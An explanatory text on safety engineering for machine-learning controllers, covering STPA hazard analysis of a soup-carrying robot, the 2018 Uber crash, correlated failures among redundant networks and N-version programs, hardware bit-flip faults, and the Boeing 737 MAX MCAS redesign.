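System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method used to derive the 20 safety goals for the experimental car MOBILE, turns Leveson's ideas into a procedure. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes its four steps, which apply to the soup robot as follows.

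1. Define the purpose of the analysis. Analysts list the losses to prevent, which are undesirable events such as injuring a person. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss and turn each hazard into a constraint. "Hot liquid leaves its container" becomes "Hot liquid must stay in its container".
2. Model the control structure. Analysts draw a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send and the information they get back. People count as controllers too, so the soup robot's diagram includes its owner as well as the network, the guard, the brakes and the sensors.
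3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts work out when giving, omitting or mistiming it would be dangerous.
4. Identify loss scenarios. Analysts look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, then change the design and repeat the analysis.

For the network's command to brake, the third step might produce this table.

| Brake command | Situation in which it is unsafe | Harm |
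|---|---|---|
| Missing | A child is in front of the robot | The robot hits the child |
| Given at full force | The robot is carrying an open bowl of hot soup | The soup scalds someone |
| Too late | The child is closer than the stopping distance | The robot hits the child |
| Ends too soon | The robot is standing on a ramp | The robot rolls into someone |
| Lasts too long | A wheel is on someone's foot | The wheel keeps crushing the foot |

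A robot carrying soup has to brake for a child in its path, but it must not brake hard while carrying the soup. A more reliable brake can't resolve this conflict, because the conflict exists even when the brake works.

For the fourth step, Dobbe's summary lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process it controls, feedback about the state of that process, and an accurate model of it. The soup robot's network may lack several of these without any fault. Perhaps its training penalized collisions but not spills, no sensor detects whether the bowl is full, and the training simulator contained only solid loads.

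Design changes could address these causes. When the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the surface of the soup tilts by about 11.5 degrees. In a bowl 16 cm wide, this raises the soup at the front edge by 1.6 cm, and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 1 m/s² halves the rise but doubles the stopping distance from 1 m/s, from 25 cm to 50 cm. To stop within 25 cm at this lower braking rate, the robot would have to travel at no more than 0.7 m/s. With a lid on the bowl, the robot could brake at the higher rate without spilling the soup.

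### A neural network flying in formation

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) carried out what they describe as the first STPA of a neural network controller with a guard. In their hypothetical flight test, a network flies an aircraft into formation with another flown by a human pilot. The guard adjusts the network's commands to keep the two aircraft apart and inside the permitted airspace. Safety trips also hand control to a safety pilot if the network's aircraft exceeds set limits.

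The team listed five losses, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. They then mapped 17 signals between the parts of the aircraft and its crew, and looked for ways these signals could be unsafe. The table gives some of the results.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network sends a dangerous command | Its training ignored the safety limits | Penalize violations in training, or train with the guard |
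| Guard sends an unsafe speed command | It uses feet per second, and the receiving device expects knots | Both must use the same units |
| Guard steers into the other aircraft's jet wash | It has no information about jet wash | The safety pilot must watch for this |
| Guard acts too late | Its calculation takes longer than the time available | The calculation must finish with time to spare |
| Guard sends no safe command | The crew switched it on after the aircraft had already crossed a limit | The interface must warn the crew first |

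None of these hazards requires a part to break. If the guard sends a speed of 500 in feet per second and the receiving device interprets it as knots, the commanded speed is almost 1.7 times the intended speed, even though each device works as its own designers specified.

The analysis is most useful for finding these gaps before anyone builds the system. It doesn't show that the requirements would work in flight, and Hobbs and colleagues say they are at an early stage. Some are still vague. For example, if the information about the other aircraft is too uncertain, the network's aircraft must follow "an appropriate contingency plan", but no one has written that plan yet.

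### When a car works as designed but not well enough

The car industry has a separate standard for dangers of this kind, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains how it complements ISO 26262, which deals with hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where the specification is inadequate or a component doesn't perform well enough.

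A car's pedestrian detector is inadequately specified if its range is too short for the roads the car drives on. If the range is sufficient but the network misses too many people, its performance is insufficient. In either case, harm also requires a triggering condition, such as fog or unusual clothing. A network's mistake can therefore fall under ISO 21448 even if an engineer doesn't call it a fault.

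Engineers following ISO 21448 still rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. They then set criteria for acceptable risk, look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and test the dangerous scenarios they know about. They also search for unknown dangerous scenarios, and keep searching after the car enters service.

A series of missed detections can cause a crash even though a single miss may do no harm. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and its detector processes ten images a second. The car then moves 1.4 m between images. A pedestrian comes into view 30 m ahead, and the car needs 14 m to stop at 7 m/s², which leaves 16 m. The detector can therefore miss the pedestrian in 11 successive images without a collision, but not in 12.

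If misses were independent and each image had a 5 per cent chance of one, the chance of 12 in a row would be about 1 in 4 quadrillion. But successive images look very similar, so glare that hides the pedestrian in one will probably hide them in the next. Engineers therefore need to know how long misses last as well as how often they occur.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the standard lacks a way to describe such sequences. They propose working back from dangerous behaviour, such as a car that doesn't brake, to the patterns of errors that would cause it. These patterns replace broken parts in a fault tree. An engineer can then limit how often a network may produce each pattern. Testing for a very low limit would take a long time, as it does for other rare failures.

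### The Uber crash, second by second

The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how a car can kill someone when no sensor or mechanical part has failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph at night, and the woman it killed was crossing with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
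|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
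| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to work out that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

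By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set. In such cases the software held back braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision after that, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software gave her no alert until the second was over. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

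Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

In Leveson's terms, the software had feedback about the woman but a wrong model of her movement. When the model finally placed her in the car's path, the software's rules prevented it from braking. Each rule had a reason, and the NTSB accepts that briefly delaying a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable. The danger came from combining that delay with poor predictions, a rule against braking hard just to make a crash less severe, and a distracted operator.

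Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

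Whether a fault count would have exposed the danger depends on what engineers counted. Duplicating Uber's sensors and computers would have made the car more tolerant of hardware faults without correcting the software's predictions. But under the space station rule, an operator's error counts as a failure. If engineers had also treated a wrong prediction as an ordinary event, they would have seen that one inattentive operator was enough to cause a death, so the car could tolerate no failures (N = 0). The NTSB criticizes Uber for removing a layer of redundancy when it switched off the Volvo system.

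After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on, retained objects' earlier positions, removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast. By a simple calculation, braking this way from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to about 23 mph. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also reran the sensor data through newer software. The company said this software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before that time. But Uber's developers already knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle hazards they had not yet found.

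### Robots that take open-ended instructions

A driverless car has a fairly narrow job, but a household robot may have to do whatever its owner says. Chen and colleagues argue that the usual hazard analysis, in which engineers go through a fixed list of functions, therefore doesn't work for such a robot. Its designers may not have anticipated requests like "Bring me the soup" or "put the roses next to the balloons."

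No safety team could discuss every combination of task and circumstances that a household robot might face. If a home contains 200 objects and a robot can do 20 things with each, the robot has 4,000 possible tasks. Suppose ten circumstances can affect each task, such as a wet floor or a child nearby. They form 45 pairs, which makes 180,000 combinations of a task and two circumstances.

The list of losses can still be short. Hobbs and colleagues note that analyses of this kind use fewer than a dozen high-level hazards, and "robot injures a person" has the same severity class whether the cause is spilled soup or a rose thorn. But engineers can't list every way each loss could happen. Limiting the arm's force protects against many of them, including some that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't prevent soup from spilling.

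ARGOS uses a language model to generate these scenarios. It picks out the important items in an instruction, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks up their physical properties in a set of rules written by experts. The model then describes how up to three risk factors could combine to cause harm. In a second stage, it writes a safety requirement using the robot's specifications and relevant passages from standards. For the soup, it produced a limit on how hard the robot may brake when carrying something hot.

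Chen and colleagues started with 48 situations involving vulnerable people, dangerous surroundings or risky objects, and ARGOS expanded them into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared ARGOS with a plain prompt and with a prompt that told the model to reason through the physics step by step. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Three human reviewers also scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced each one. The average scores for that sample were as follows.

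| Method | Physical realism: model | Physical realism: people | Rare or hidden risks: model | Rare or hidden risks: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 8.8 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| ARGOS | 9.5 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

ARGOS came first with both the human reviewers and the language model, but the model's scores were about 1.5 points too high overall. The model also rated the step-by-step prompt slightly above the plain one for finding rare risks, while the human reviewers rated the plain one higher. In a case about delivering hot water, the step-by-step prompt had produced six variations on slipping. A language model can therefore rate a long list as thorough even when it covers few different hazards.

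The expert rules seem to matter more than the standards. A language model gave the requirements from the full method an average score of 7.97. Removing the standards lowered the score to 7.85, while removing the rules instead lowered it to 7.28, slightly below the 7.38 for a plain prompt.

These scores measure how good the scenarios look, but not how many real hazards the method misses. Researchers could measure that by giving ARGOS the circumstances of past accidents and counting how many of the accidents it predicts. The method may also overlook properties that the experts left out of the rules. Chen and colleagues see ARGOS as an assistant for experts, who would still have to judge its output.

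Judging the hazards can take much longer than generating them. Hong and colleagues used a language model for parts of an STPA of a simple app that recommends walking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards for 145 losses, which they merged into 50 with human supervision. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. STPA normally takes experts a lot of time, so using a language model could make it more practical, but a robot that can injure people needs more careful review than a trail app.

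### Combining STPA with fault counts

Severity still matters in STPA. Hobbs and colleagues note that analysts often list accidents in order of priority, and their own list starts with death or injury. The soup robot shows why engineers need such a ranking. Gentler braking makes a scald less likely but a collision more likely, so the safety team has to decide which would be worse. That depends on the robot's weight and speed and on how hot the soup is.

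STPA doesn't replace redundancy either. Hobbs and colleagues call for two to four separate paths for the safety pilot's commands, and suggest duplicating the guard's calculation as one protection against its faults. Their analysis identifies where a fault would be dangerous, but the rule for choosing between two paths and four comes from a fault tolerance number.

| Hazard | Counting faults | STPA |
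|---|---|---|
| Both steering motors burn out | Finds it and sets how many faults the car must survive | Finds that the steering may not respond, but sets no number |
| One bracket holds both laser scanners | Finds it if engineers include the bracket in the cut sets | Finds it if analysts consider the bracket as a cause |
| Two devices use different units | Misses it if engineers list only broken parts | Finds it if analysts check how each device reads the signal |
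| Hard braking spills hot soup | Misses it because nothing has failed | Finds it if analysts consider what the robot carries |

The table is based on how the methods work, not on a trial. Hobbs and colleagues did not also analyze their aircraft by counting faults, and Chen and colleagues compared ARGOS with other prompts, not with engineers using STPA. As a result, neither study shows how many hazards each method would miss on the same machine. STPA also requires an accurate diagram of the control structure, which analysts must redraw if the machine changes its own controller in service.

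Engineers can use STPA to find the constraints and then apply a fault count to the equipment that enforces them. Suppose the soup robot's team requires a closed lid on every hot load and classifies a scald as critical, with N = 1. If the robot relies on one sensor to check the lid before leaving, a fault in that sensor could let it leave with an open bowl. The robot therefore needs a second, independent way to check the lid, or a container that nobody can load onto it until the lid is closed.

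## Whether redundant learned controllers fail together

The soup robot's second check on the lid helps only if it detects open bowls that the first misses. Suppose each check uses a camera and its own neural network, and the developers trained both networks on photographs of the same few bowls. Both might mistake a thick white soup for a lid, and the robot would then set off with an open bowl even though every part worked. One gap in the training data would defeat both checks, so the robot would have N = 0 for the hazard of scalding someone, although its team required N = 1.

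The fault tolerance number is a count of independent faults, so two or three learned controllers satisfy a requirement only if they rarely fail on the same input. ASIL decomposition, which splits a requirement between two parts of a system, depends on the same condition. Engineers have been testing this condition since the 1980s, first on handwritten programs and more recently on neural networks.

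### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a robot stops if either of two networks detects a person in front of it. Each network misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person 1 time in a million.

Now suppose 10 per cent of each network's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a coat the same grey as the floor. Shared misses then occur 1 time in 10,000, and each network misses another 9 people in 10,000 on its own. The probability that both miss the same person is

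0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

This is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the figure for independent misses. For *n* networks that each fail with probability *p* and share a fraction β of their failures, the formula is

*P* ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The number of networks appears only in the second term, so extra networks can't bring *P* below β*p*. The table gives the probability that every network misses the same person when *p* is 0.001.

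| Share of failures in common (β) | Two networks | Three networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If 10 per cent of failures are common to all the networks, adding a third network lowers the probability that they all fail by less than 1 per cent. Hodson and colleagues note that spacecraft engineers estimate such fractions, called beta factors, for their risk calculations.

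Independence would also greatly reduce the 3 billion hours of testing needed to support a rate of one accident in a billion hours. If an accident required two independent controllers to fail in the same hour, each could fail as often as once in about 32,000 hours, and about 120,000 hours of testing for each would be enough. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive a similar reduction for driverless cars, but warn that it shrinks when failures are correlated.

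### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs and uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

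Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

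The programmers had made similar mistakes without any contact with one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university does not seem to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong.

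The result angered supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that his group had never tested its own programs for independence. A NASA-led study that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested 20 programs written under a process close to the one the critics preferred, and it also rejected independence.

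Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, because the critics offered no controlled comparison to show that a better process makes failures independent. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still described fault correlation as a debatable topic years later in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

The two sides also disagreed about what a failure is. One critic argued that if three programs give three different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and so doesn't output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. Which view is right depends on whether the machine has a safe state. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed, which stops the trains. A car on a motorway has no such state, so a disagreement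 between its programs is a failure.

Voting reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the average group of three failed on 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the share of the expected improvement that voting delivers. For Knight and Leveson's programs, that share is about 94 per cent, even though the groups of three failed more than 30 times as often as independence would predict. The second figure is more useful to an engineer who has to meet a limit on failures.

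*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different agents didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

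Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 avoided the shared mistakes and never failed. Voting helped the others very little, since they failed about 416 times each on average and 419 times at worst.

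### Separately trained networks

A developer can easily get a second network by training the same design again from different random starting values. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports that small image classifiers trained this way get mostly the same images wrong. Of the images that at least one of two networks misclassified, about 70 per cent were misclassified by both. If the two networks are equally accurate, then when one gets an image wrong, the other does too roughly 83 per cent of the time, so the second network would prevent only about one failure in six.

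The overlap in errors was smaller between networks of very different sizes, falling to 35 per cent between the smallest network and one with about 200 times as many parameters. The smaller network also makes more mistakes, so a designer who varies size to get different errors has to accept a less accurate channel. Errors were more alike between two architectures of similar size than between different sizes of one architecture, so changing the architecture doesn't guarantee different errors.

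Architecture mattered more in a recent driving experiment. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) collected 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a simulated car. They compared five different detectors that used the central camera with one detector that used all five cameras. They counted an error when a detector missed an object or wrongly reported one. The table shows the average share of objects on which every version was wrong.

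| Number of versions | Different detectors, one camera | One detector, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

The second detector halved the shared errors, while the fifth reduced them by less than one percentage point. The extra cameras helped less, but they were at most 60 cm from the central one, and the researchers judged them by what the central camera could see.

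These figures assume that the car always uses whichever version is right, so they are the best that any voting rule could achieve, and real rules do worse. If the car accepts every object that any detector reports, it also accepts every false alarm. If it accepts only objects that all five report, it loses any that even one detector missed, and all five were right about only 62.8 per cent of objects. The warehouse robot's blocking devices involved the same trade-off, between unwanted movement and failure to move.

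Nagao and Machida also tested every pair from a set of seven detectors. Their results include the share of objects on which at least one detector in the pair was wrong, which makes it possible to calculate how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. Three of these pairs illustrate the range of results.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most that independence would predict |
|---|---|---|
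| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two detectors from one family were wrong together almost four times as often as independent detectors would be, and FCOS and SSD almost twice as often. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports, from tests on tabular and text data, that models with similar architectures tend to make similar errors. Pairing dissimilar detectors helps, but a pair that is wrong about 7 per cent of objects still fails far more often than safety standards allow.

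Separate training data might be expected to help more. In their 2021 experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues kept the data, architecture and training of their networks apart, and still found a correlation of close to 0.6 between the errors of even the most diverse ones. If two networks each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

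If each network fails with probability *p* = 0.001 and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.6, both fail in about 6 cases in 10,000. The second network would prevent 40 per cent of the first network's failures, compared with 99.9 per cent if it were independent. However, the networks only classified handwritten characters and small photographs, and the correlation may differ for rarer errors or for the tasks of a real car.

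The team also penalized groups of networks for making mistakes together. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, worked better, though the errors were still not independent. These simulated sensors, like the cameras in Nagao and Machida's car, differed only in their point of view, so neither experiment compared different types of sensor, such as a camera and a radar.

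Even a well-chosen pair of networks is hard to prove reliable, because showing that the two rarely fail together takes as much testing as measuring the pair's reliability directly. Suppose each network fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the pair is required to fail together on no more than 1 in a million. Engineers then have to show that the second network fails on at most 1 in 1,000 of the inputs where the first fails. For 95 per cent confidence, they need about 3,000 failures of the first network, with the second correct every time. Collecting these takes about 3 million inputs, as many as they would need to test the pair directly.

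Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that redundant versions fail independently when the software must be extremely reliable. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom. Ruling out a pair that fails together is much easier, since a few thousand images can be enough to show that two detectors make the same mistakes.

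### Hardware faults inside a network

Identical copies of a network can still protect a machine against hardware faults. If radiation corrupts the memory of one computer, a second computer with its own memory still holds the correct parameters. Three computers that process the same image with the same network should give the same output, so a voter can spot the one that differs. Three copies can therefore tolerate one computer fault, even though they cannot tolerate a mistake that the network learned (N = 0).

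Outputs from different networks are harder to compare than outputs from identical copies. Two healthy detectors will usually draw slightly different boxes around the same pedestrian, so the voter has to allow for some disagreement, and a small hardware error may go unnoticed.

Piuri (2001) argued in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* that one corrupted parameter can do a lot of harm, even in a network with millions of parameters. A neuron can absorb an error if its output is already close to its maximum or minimum, but otherwise it passes the error on to every neuron it feeds. In his simulations, even single errors had a significant effect on the output. Retraining the network with the faulty part in place reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

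Because of the way computers store numbers, a small fault can have a very large effect. A parameter of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if one particular bit flips. Multiplying by that number can overwhelm everything else the network has calculated.

*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues) tested such faults in two driving systems. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research system that drives by itself in a simulator. OpenPilot, a driver assistance system for more than 250 car models, returns control to the driver when its checks detect a problem. In each simulated drive, the researchers flipped two bits in a single parameter. They chose some parameters at random and others because they contributed most to the network's accuracy. They counted driving too close to the car ahead or too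 far out of the lane as a hazard.

| Parameter with the fault | LBC: accident | OpenPilot: hazard | OpenPilot: accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Among the 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Among the 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% | 0.5% |

Most faults did no harm, so the networks had some natural resistance. But corrupting one of LBC's roughly 21 million parameters could still crash the car. When it did, the car was usually in danger within the first two seconds. OpenPilot had far fewer accidents, mainly because the driver could take over. A driverless car would need some other way to recover.

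The experiment also shows why random testing can make a controller seem safer than it is. LBC has about 21 billion possible double-bit faults, and the standard practice is to try about 1,000 at random. Schmedding and colleagues found accidents more than twice as often by targeting the most important parameters. They ranked parameters by multiplying each one by its gradient, which measures how strongly the network's error responds to changes in that parameter, and squaring the result.

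Conventional protection deals with many of these faults. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones, which the computer could fix by loading a clean copy of the parameter. Three flipped bits can escape detection. Another method, Ranger, records the normal range of values inside the network and cuts off anything outside it. It made LBC safer on straight roads, bends and junctions in all the weather conditions tested, but some faults still caused accidents.

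### Channels that fail for different reasons

A second channel should count towards N only for the faults it can survive. The table compares four possible second channels for a robot that already has a camera and a network. Each has its own computer and power supply.

| Second channel | First computer fails | Dirt covers the first camera | First network misreads the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, same camera | Protects | Does not protect | Does not protect |
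| Different network, same camera | Protects | Does not protect | Protects in some cases |
| Same network, second camera | Protects | Protects | Protects in some cases |
| Laser scanner with conventional software | Protects | Protects | Protects if the scanner detects the danger |

A channel that fails for different reasons from the others can be valuable even if it is less reliable. The two networks that share 10 per cent of their failures together miss 1 person in 10,000, and a third network of the same kind would hardly change that figure. Adding a scanner that misses 1 person in 100, ten times as many as either network, would reduce it to about 1 in a million if the scanner's misses were unrelated to theirs.

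Sensors that use different physical principles are the best candidates for redundancy. A camera needs light from the scene, a laser scanner supplies its own, and an ultrasonic sensor uses sound. Thick steam could block the view of both the camera and the scanner, while the ultrasonic sensor might still detect a person. For the soup robot, a switch that the lid presses when it closes would be a better backup than a second camera, because the colour of the soup can't affect the switch.

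Separate sensors with conventional software, like the guards described earlier, also share no training data with the network, but they can still share an assumption with it. Designers who never considered that someone might be lying on the floor may mount the scanner too high to detect that person and leave such people out of the network's training data. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

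Spacecraft engineers therefore look at much more than whether two channels have different designs. Hodson and colleagues list dissimilarity as one influence on common-cause failures, along with physical separation, complexity, maintenance, the competence of the staff and the system's record in testing and service. They recommend three searches for common causes:

- equipment installed close together, such as two computers in one bay;
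- particular threats, such as a fire or a fluid leak;
- shared designs and software.

Independent safety engineers usually do this analysis and repeat it as the design changes. NASA typically has to approve the remaining common causes before engineers build the system.

The voting rule also has to suit the mixture of channels. In one of Hodson and colleagues' examples, a lander has three altimeters and its computers use the middle reading. If the altimeters report 500, 502 and 900 metres, the lander uses 502 and ignores the faulty one. But if two of the three were networks that estimate height from camera images, both could mistake a field of small rocks for distant boulders and report 900 and 905 metres while a laser correctly reports 500. The lander would then use 900 and ignore the correct reading.

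A designer who adds a dissimilar channel to catch the networks' shared mistakes must therefore let that channel override them, at least when ignoring it could kill someone. The warehouse robot can do this by stopping whenever its scanner detects something, whatever the networks output. The lander cannot stop in mid-descent, and acting on a false low reading can be as dangerous as acting on a false high one, so it needs enough dissimilar altimeters to outvote two networks that make the same mistake.

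## How a change of behaviour invalidates a fixed assignment

Suppose the warehouse robot has passed its safety review, with enough brakes and scanners to meet every requirement in its assignment. A few months later, the developers retrain its network on recordings from the warehouse so that the robot spends less time waiting for people to open doors. It now pushes doors open with its arm. The motors, sensors and assignment are the same, but the assignment is no longer valid for the robot's new behaviour.

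### A robot that learns to open doors

An assignment can go out of date in four ways:

- an actuator becomes able to cause an event that it could not cause before;
- a known event becomes more severe;
- a guard's assumptions stop holding;
- channels that were independent come to share a cause.

The retrained robot could do all four. In the original table, the failure mode "arm does not act when needed" had N = 0, because a robot with a limp arm only blocked an aisle. But one of the doors is a spring-loaded steel fire door at the top of a staircase. If the arm loses power while holding it open, the door swings back at whoever is following the robot. An 80 kg door one metre wide, with its edge moving at 2 m/s, has a kinetic energy of about 53 J, six times that of the 9 J bump that the team accepted as a bruise. It could knock someone down the stairs. The entry should now be N = 2, but it is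 still N = 0, so a single fault can cause the accident.

Dropping a load has also become more dangerous. The team classed it as critical, with N = 1, because a dropped crate would fall only half a metre from the gripper to the floor. The robot can now carry crates through the door onto a landing four metres above a packing area. A 15 kg crate hits the ground with about 590 J after a four-metre fall, compared with about 74 J after half a metre. A crate dropped from the landing could kill someone below, so the gripper needs N = 2 as well.

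The collision guard brakes when a person is 1.4 m from the front of the robot's body, just enough distance to stop from 2 m/s. Since the retraining, the robot has often driven towards doors with its arm stretched 0.8 m in front of it. If someone steps into its path, the robot travels 0.4 m before the brakes take hold, and the arm hits the person 0.2 m later at about 1.8 m/s. The brakes and scanners all work, but the designers measured the stopping distance from the robot's body instead of the end of its outstretched arm. The scanners also can't detect someone standing behind a closed door.

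The two scanners were supposed to be independent of the network's computer and of each other, so an unintended start could injure someone only if the computer and both scanners failed. But when the arm reaches low across the front of the robot, it blocks both scanners' view. A fault in the computer can therefore start the drive and block both scanners, which reduces N against an unintended start from 2 to 0. Two separately trained networks could similarly lose their independence if their developers retrained both on the same recordings.

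After retraining, the robot needs more fault tolerance because of the door and the falling crate, but it has less because its outstretched arm can blind the scanners. A team that only ranks the events again would correct the entries for the door and the crate but miss the arm's effect on the scanners.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change of behaviour can also invalidate a fixed assignment for software that does not learn. Boeing's engineers wrote a flight control function for the 737 MAX by hand and later made it more powerful.

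The function, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It did this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a sensor near the nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

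This design was consistent with the severity class Boeing had chosen. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate unintended MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a blog post that refers to the final report on one of the accidents, gives the class as "major". The FAA's rules allow a single failure to cause a major failure condition but not a catastrophic one.

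The assessment in effect treated the pilots as a guard, and the severity class held only if they reacted quickly enough. Boeing told the committee that its experts had considered a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS repeatedly, and had concluded that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. But from July 2015, Boeing had recorded that a pilot typically took about four seconds to react, and that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing never shared this with the FAA.

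In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing redesigned MCAS to correct this. The table combines the committee's account with AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, which cites the New York Times.

| | Original design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
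| When it could act | At higher speeds | At lower speeds too |
| What could trigger it | A high angle of attack together with a high load factor | A high angle of attack from one sensor |

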